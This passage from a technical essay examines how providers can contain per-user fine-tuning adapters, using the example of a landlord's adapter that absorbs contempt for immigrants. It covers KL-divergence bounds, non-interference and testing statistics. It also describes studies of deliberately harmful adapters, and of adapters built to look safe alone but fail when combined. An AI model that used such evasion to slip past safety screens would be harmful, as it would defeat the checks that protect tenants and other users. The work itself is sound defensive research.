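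The simplest remedy is to remove the adapter's answers from the conversation whenever the gate closes. Huang and colleagues classed 36.4% of users' later messages as self-contained, so these needed no history. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) notes that when users reveal a task bit by bit, a model's earlier answers make it less likely, on average, to answer correctly, and that leaving them out recovers much of the loss. But in Huang and colleagues' main tests, which used ordinary conversations, keeping only the user's messages made the answers slightly worse. A model can't follow a request such as "make the second paragraph shorter" without the earlier answer.

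One-sentence summaries of earlier answers often worked better than the full text. They would probably remove much of the adapter's tone but could still pass on its opinions. The landlord's own messages also remain in the conversation, and gating the adapter cannot stop the base model from responding to them.

Memory features can carry the adapter's influence into later conversations. If the assistant saves a note about a tenant while the adapter is on, that note may appear in the base model's prompt months later. The provider may already record which saved answers came from an adapter, to keep them out of shared training. If so, it can do the same for notes and leave both out of prompts when the gate is closed.

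### Tastes and values

Gating works best for tastes about subjects that are easy to name. Suppose a user likes slow Japanese films. A classifier can recognise most requests for film recommendations, and the adapter is not useful for other requests. Mistakes also do little harm. If the gate wrongly stays closed, the user gets an ordinary recommendation, and if it opens during a question about tax, the worst likely result is an irrelevant mention of a film.

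Values often apply to subjects that nobody names in advance. Someone who cares about thrift may want the assistant to consider it when suggesting recipes, holidays, repairs and birthday presents. A gate that switches the adapter on only for questions about money would miss most of these, but widening it to cover them all would leave the adapter on nearly all the time and do little to limit its effects. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, for example, decided which value adapters to load for each question but never left all of them off.

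For values like these, the provider could leave the adapter on by default and list the cases where it must be off, such as medical advice, legal notices and code that ranks people. This fits the user's wishes better, but if the provider forgets to list a subject, the adapter acts where it shouldn't, whereas forgetting one on a list of permitted subjects only makes the answer less personal.

The landlord's contempt is for immigrants, who come up in questions about leases, repairs, job applications and school places. Often the only sign that a question involves an immigrant is a surname. A classifier can recognise immigration as a subject, as it can the film lover's subject, but a gate that looks for it would miss these questions. The mistake would be harmless only if the adapter were off by default.

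## Writing a containment guarantee and finding evidence for it

When a hard gate leaves the landlord's adapter off, his provider can promise that the answer came from the base model's weights alone. When the adapter is on, the provider has to promise a limit on what it may change instead. A promise that "the adapter is contained" is too vague to test, because no result would show it to be false.

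### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee that someone could test has five parts:

- *The prompts covered.* These are the protected prompts, such as tenancy letters or medical questions. The provider should also say where its test prompts come from, since letters invented by testers may differ from the ones landlords request.
- *The behaviour compared.* This could be the full probability distribution over answers or one feature of them, such as whether a letter is needlessly harsh. The provider also has to name the comparison, for example the base model or a neutral adapter.
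- *The permitted difference.* No test can show a difference of exactly zero in a sampled rate, so the guarantee needs a number.
- *The confidence.* A limit estimated from a sample could be wrong, and the provider should say how likely that is.
- *The conditions under which it lapses.* A test result applies to the adapter and base model that the provider tested, and both will change.

For the landlord, the provider might promise that loading his adapter raises the share of needlessly harsh tenancy letters by at most 1 percentage point over the base model's share. It could make this promise with 95% confidence for prompts sampled from landlords' real requests, and the promise would last until the provider next changes the adapter or the base model.

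Suppose both versions write harsh letters 2% of the time in the test. With 100 letters from each, the adapter could still be raising the rate by as much as 3.3 percentage points. The provider needs about 1,060 letters from each version, all on separate prompts, to lower that limit to 1 point.

### Non-interference

Computer security has a much stricter standard, called non-interference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for systems that many people share. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see.

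To apply the definition, take any sequence of commands w. Delete every command that came from group G, and call the shortened sequence P(w). Group G doesn't interfere with user u if

what u sees after w = what u sees after P(w)

for every possible w. A security policy is then a set of such requirements. SRI, the research institute where the two worked, credits the idea with giving military security policies a formal basis.

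The definition compares two runs of the system, one with the commands and one without. A log of the answers the landlord received therefore can't establish non-interference, however harmless they look, because it omits the answers he would have received without the training. A sample of comparisons can't prove it either, since the equation has to hold for every sequence.

Non-interference is a realistic aim between the landlord and his neighbour. If the provider deleted everything he ever wrote, her answers should have exactly the same probabilities as before. Separate weights and correctly labelled caches can achieve this, as long as the server loads the right adapter. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out checking who a user is, so the provider has to secure that step separately.

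Within the landlord's own account, the commands to delete are the training runs on his writings about immigration, and the outputs to compare are his answers to protected prompts. A loaded adapter practically never passes, because BAx is almost never exactly zero. A hard gate can pass, and it fits well with Goguen and Meseguer's conditional version of the definition, which applies the requirement only when some condition on the earlier commands is true. Here the condition would be that the gate has stayed closed for the whole conversation, which also excludes conversations containing text the adapter wrote earlier.

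No useful personal assistant can meet the standard on every prompt. If training on the landlord's writings never affected the answers he gets, the provider would have personalised nothing. A broad value such as thrift should also affect the answers to all but a few prompts. A provider can therefore promise non-interference for a short list of subjects where the adapter stays off, but it needs a weaker guarantee for the rest.

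### A limit on the distance from the base model

One weaker guarantee allows the adapter to change answers to protected prompts, but only slightly. For every protected prompt x,

D(adapted model's answers to x, base model's answers to x) ≤ k

where D is a measure of distance between probability distributions, such as KL divergence, and k is the limit.

Copyright research has used guarantees of this kind. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work. In the strictest version, no single output, and therefore no kind of output, may be more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. With k = 1, a kind of output that the safe model produces 0.1% of the time can occur at most 0.2% of the time.

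KL divergence limits only the average of the logarithm of that ratio, so a few outputs can still become far more likely. The paper's bound for KL therefore also requires that the logarithm is rarely far from its average, and the limit increases by the probability that it is.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits the divergence of the whole answer for every input. It combines a safe model, trained only on permissively licensed text, with a more capable one that may reproduce copyrighted text. A provider could try using the base model as the safe model and the adapted model as the more capable one. The service would then enforce the limit as it wrote each answer instead of estimating the divergence from a sample, but it would have to run both models and exempt the target prompts.

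Meeting such a limit doesn't rule out the harm. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this kind of copyright guarantee and still enable word-for-word copying. A provider that limits the distance should therefore also test for harsh letters and biased scripts.

The larger weakness is that an adapted model can pass while inheriting the base model's faults. If the base model already writes colder letters to tenants with foreign surnames, an adapted model that does exactly the same has a distance of zero.

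An adapter that stays close to a good base model isn't necessarily close to a good adviser either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance, where two places near a third must be near each other. Suppose a careful lawyer never recommends an illegal eviction, while the base model and the adapted model each do so in 0.1% of answers. The adapted model's divergence from the base model is zero, and the lawyer's is only 0.001 nats. But because the adapted model sometimes gives advice that the lawyer never gives, its divergence from the lawyer is infinite.

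### What a small divergence permits

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, as Cohen and colleagues note for models that generate one token at a time. If a provider reports a seemingly negligible average of 0.001 nats per token, the divergence over 500 tokens is 0.5 nats.

The provider has to take the average over text that the adapted model wrote. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the divergence between two policies as an average over the situations that the changed policy reaches. A provider that measures the divergence on the base model's answers can miss passages that only the adapted model would write.

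Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a limit on changes in probability. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any outcome, where an outcome can be any set of answers, such as all the harsh ones. According to the inequality,

total-variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2)

so 0.5 nats allows a distance of up to √0.25, or 0.5. On this bound alone, an outcome with a probability of 10% under the base model could have a probability of 60% with the adapter loaded.

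For rare outcomes, a more direct calculation gives a tighter limit. Sort all possible answers into two groups, harmful and harmless. Grouping can't increase the divergence, so if the base model's harm rate is q and the adapted model's is p, then

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ total KL

The table shows the highest p this allows when q is 0.1% and the average is 0.001 nats per token.

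| Length of answer | Total KL | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.05 nats | 0.16 | 2.3% |
| 500 tokens | 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 13% |
| 2,000 tokens | 2 nats | 1.00 (no limit) | 39% |

These are worst cases, in which the adapter uses its whole allowance to make one harmful outcome more likely. A typical adapter probably spreads its changes over harmless choices of wording. But the KL figure alone does not rule out the worst case, and the landlord's adapter does shift the model's outputs in a consistent direction.

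To ensure that a 0.1% harm rate at most doubles, the total for the answer would have to stay below about 0.0004 nats. For a 500-token answer, that is less than a millionth of a nat per token.

Cohen and colleagues still prefer limiting KL to limiting total variation, because KL heavily penalises a model for doing things the base model would almost never do. But the limit must be strict. Even if total KL is limited to 0.5 nats, an outcome with a base probability of one in a million can reach about 5%.

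They also proved that a KL limit may barely restrain a model trained to maximise a score when it faces a new kind of situation. The proof assumes that the base model is an idealised imitator of trusted people. Such an imitator can't rule out unusual behaviour in a new situation, so a model that behaves unusually there diverges little from it. Their experiment with a real language model gave the argument some support. The result matters less for adapters that imitate a user's text than for those trained by scoring answers.

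### Rules that hold for every user

The other weaker guarantee drops the comparison with the base model. It sets rules that every answer must follow, whatever the user prefers, and limits how often the assistant may break them. For the landlord's assistant, the rules might include these:

- If only the tenant's surname changes, a letter keeps the same notice period, demands and tone.
- Code that ranks rental applicants doesn't use their names or nationality.
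- Advice about a sick child mentions any symptom that needs urgent care.

The surname rule is a simple example of non-interference. Changing the surname should change nothing in the letter except the salutation.

Such rules also cover target prompts, which a distance limit has to exempt. The landlord's assistant could share his opinion of an immigration bill but would still have to treat his tenants equally. A base model that replies more coldly to tenants with foreign surnames also breaks the rule, so the provider has to correct it before promising anything about adapters.

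However, the guarantee covers only what its writers thought to include. For example, an adapter could satisfy all three rules and still give worse tax advice.

### Who chooses the rules

Goguen and Meseguer describe four steps: find out what a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical. They expected different organisations to need different policies, and wanted a system's users to be satisfied that it was secure enough for their purposes.

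This favours leaving the choice to users. Someone who writes crime novels needs different rules from someone who runs a school, and both know their work better than the provider does. A provider with customers in many countries also has no special authority on contested moral questions. If it writes one set of rules for all of them, its mistakes and commercial interests affect everyone. It might forbid useful medical advice mainly to avoid being sued.

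But the landlord's assistant also affects people who don't use it. He has no reason to choose a rule that protects his tenants from his own contempt. They can't see his settings or escape them by switching providers. His daughter can't choose the rules for her medical advice either. These are the reasons for a common floor, a small set of rules that no user can turn off.

The two arguments mostly concern different rules. The case for user choice is strongest when the user bears the consequences, as with the tone of his reading suggestions or the political opinions he wants to hear. A floor is easiest to justify when the assistant's output decides something about another person, such as who gets a flat. A provider can therefore limit the floor to a few rules against harming others and let users choose the rest.

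Some cases will remain disputed. The landlord's leaflet about his immigrant tenants expresses an opinion, but it also affects people who live in his building. Where the law forbids discrimination between tenants, the provider can base its floor on that law. Elsewhere it has to decide for itself, and it should publish the rules so that people who don't use the service can object to them.

### What a clean test establishes

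Suppose the provider tests the surname rule on 3,000 independent prompts and finds no breaches. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The provider can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. For any test that finds no breaches, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

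A service that handles 10 million such requests a day could pass this test and still break the rule 10,000 times a day. A guarantee of at most ten breaches a day, which is one per million requests, would require 3 million clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. In practice, a clean test often establishes less, for several reasons:

- *Repeated prompts.* A tester who samples 30 answers to each of 100 prompts also has 3,000 answers. If the answers to one prompt nearly always pass or fail together, they count as only about 100 trials, and the limit is 3%.
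- *Small groups.* If 150 of the 3,000 prompts concern tenants, the limit for tenancy questions alone is 2%, twenty times the overall limit.
- *Repeated attempts.* An adapter that breaks the rule 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of a clean test. If the provider runs five separate tests, the chance that at least one is clean is 23%, so it has to report all five.
- *Missed breaches.* If the judge model notices only half of the breaches, the true limit is twice as high.

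All of this concerns a single adapter, so to make a claim about its whole service, the provider has to sample adapters too. If it tests 300 chosen at random and finds none bad, it can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all its adapters are bad. With a million users, up to 10,000 adapters could still be bad, including the landlord's.

The limit is higher if the test of each adapter is weak. Suppose a bad adapter fails on 1% of prompts, and the provider tries 100 prompts on each adapter. The provider will miss a bad adapter 37% of the time, so 300 clean results rule out only a share of bad adapters above about 1.6%. A provider should report both the number of adapters tested and the number of prompts per adapter, because they limit different risks.

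### Evidence from the weights

Behavioural tests are expensive, so a provider might look for a guarantee in the adapter's weights. In principle, the size of the weights gives a limit that holds for every prompt, including those nobody thought to test. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch any vector, so

length of BAx ≤ (spectral norm of BA) × (length of x)

This is hard to turn into a limit on answers. Each later layer can enlarge the change, and a worst-case bound has to multiply together the most that each layer could enlarge it. Suppose an adapter at layer 10 of a 32-layer model changes the residual stream by 0.1% of its length, and each of the 22 later layers can enlarge a change by a factor of at most 1.5. The factors multiply to about 7,500, so the bound rules out almost nothing, since it allows a final change over seven times as long as the original vector.

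The factor of 1.5 is invented, and real changes may grow far less or even shrink. But the bound is valid only with the true worst-case factor for every layer, which is hard to establish for a large model. Small changes can also do harm, as when Hou and Wang's news adapter changed some medical answers. A norm bound is therefore most useful when the weights are so close to zero that the adapter barely does anything.

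The size of an adapter's weights also reveals little about what it has learned. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, some harmless and some deliberately bad. The norms rose steadily with the number of training steps, but adapters trained for the same time to be harmful and to be unhelpful had the same pattern of norms. In a preliminary set, the adapters' summary measures at 600 steps were within 4% of the healthy average, although their behaviour differed most at that point.

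Paul therefore tried a finer screening method that doesn't require running the model:

1. Multiply B and A at each adapted matrix, and break the result down into its main directions and their strengths.
2. Record the size of the update, how evenly its strength is spread over those directions, and how closely the directions match those of an average healthy adapter.
3. Train a simple classifier on these numbers to separate healthy adapters from bad ones, and use its score for a new adapter as a warning.

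The classifier made no mistakes on 11 adapters held back for testing. Across 24 adapters, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests when using each adapter. The average compliance rate was 26.6% for adapters trained to prefer harmful answers and 11.2% for healthy ones.

The 0.72 correlation is less useful than it looks because it mainly reflects which group an adapter belonged to. Scores clustered near 0 for healthy adapters and near 1 for bad ones. Adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near 1, but they complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests.

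Training method is also a confound. The healthy adapters learned by imitating good answers, while the bad ones learned from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise the training method. This weakens the main result, though it can't explain how the classifier told harmful adapters from unhelpful ones, since both learned from pairs.

The method failed when Paul applied it to adapters made in a third way, by converting steering vectors directly into weights. The classifier gave each of them a lower warning score than any bad adapter it had learned to detect. This failure is hard to interpret because the converted adapters made the model write incoherent text. An automated safety judge labelled nearly all of that text unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 of the answers.

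A provider that trains every adapter the same way might still use such a screen to decide which ones to test first. The provider would need known bad adapters made with its own training method, preferably ones that went wrong through ordinary users' data. Paul's bad adapters were all deliberately constructed, on one base model. A low score for the landlord's adapter wouldn't be evidence that his letters are fair.

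### When to test again

A guarantee lapses when the provider retrains the adapter, because even a short update can bring back spillover that careful training had suppressed. If a million users' adapters change every week, testing each with 3,000 prompts would take 3 billion answers a week. Testing 300 adapters chosen at random would take 900,000 answers, which is feasible, but the results would support a claim about the provider's training process, not about any one user's adapter. The provider can also run the full test on adapters that seem risky, such as those trained on hostile writing.

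The guarantee also lapses when the base model changes. Even if the provider could keep the same adapter, the adapter would receive different inputs, and later layers would respond differently to its output. Schneider and colleagues require fresh baseline answers for their deletion check whenever the base model or a shared expert changes. A distance limit needs fresh baseline answers too, since an answer close to the old base model's may be far from the new one's.

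Finally, the provider has to test again before it combines adapters. The updates add up at each matrix, but their combined effect on an answer can be abrupt. Suppose the base model scores a polite sentence 3 points higher than a harsh one, and each of two adapters reduces that lead by 2. The polite sentence still leads by 1 point with either adapter alone, but the harsh one leads by 1 point when both are applied.

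In *PALETTE*, Tan and colleagues argue that separately trained adapters can be added together if each has been trained to change almost nothing outside its own domain. This is reasonable, but it depends on how well that training worked. Even on its own, their cybersecurity adapter weakened refusals outside its domain, and several such effects could add up. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) shows that adapters built to look safe individually can fail when combined, although pairing them with an unrelated adapter mostly didn't cause this failure.

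Testing every pair of adapters soon becomes impractical, since 10,000 adapters form about 50 million pairs. A service with per-user adapters needs to test only the combinations it would load, though these can still vary widely. The Separable Expert Architecture, for example, merges the personal adapter with a mixture of four experts that changes from request to request, so the provider should test the landlord's adapter with the mixtures that his legal, medical and coding questions produce.

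### Claims and the evidence for them

Providers who call an adapter isolated are often making several claims at once, and evidence for one claim may not support another. The table assumes that the provider repeats each test when the relevant part of the system changes.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletable:** removing the user's files removes the user's influence from the running system | Matching fingerprints of the shared files before and after training; identical next-token probabilities on fixed text once the adapter is gone; records showing that no shared model, merged adapter or saved note used the user's data or personalised answers | Generated answers that look similar after deletion |
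| **Separate between users:** one user's training never affects another's answers | A list of the parameters that training could change; code-word tests with requests from many dummy users; cache labels that identify the adapter; no shared parts built from users' adapters | A separate file for each user |
| **Narrow for one user:** the adapter changes little outside the target prompts | The five-way comparison on protected prompts at several distances, with a stated limit and confidence; or a hard gate with measured error rates and a test for text carried over from earlier answers | A low average KL divergence, small weights, a good geometric score or clean answers to a few distant questions |
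| **Safe for third parties:** the assistant treats other people acceptably, whatever the user prefers | Published rules, tested on target prompts too; letters that differ only in the tenant's surname; ranking scripts run on invented applicants; a stated limit for each affected group | Closeness to the base model, or the user's own satisfaction |
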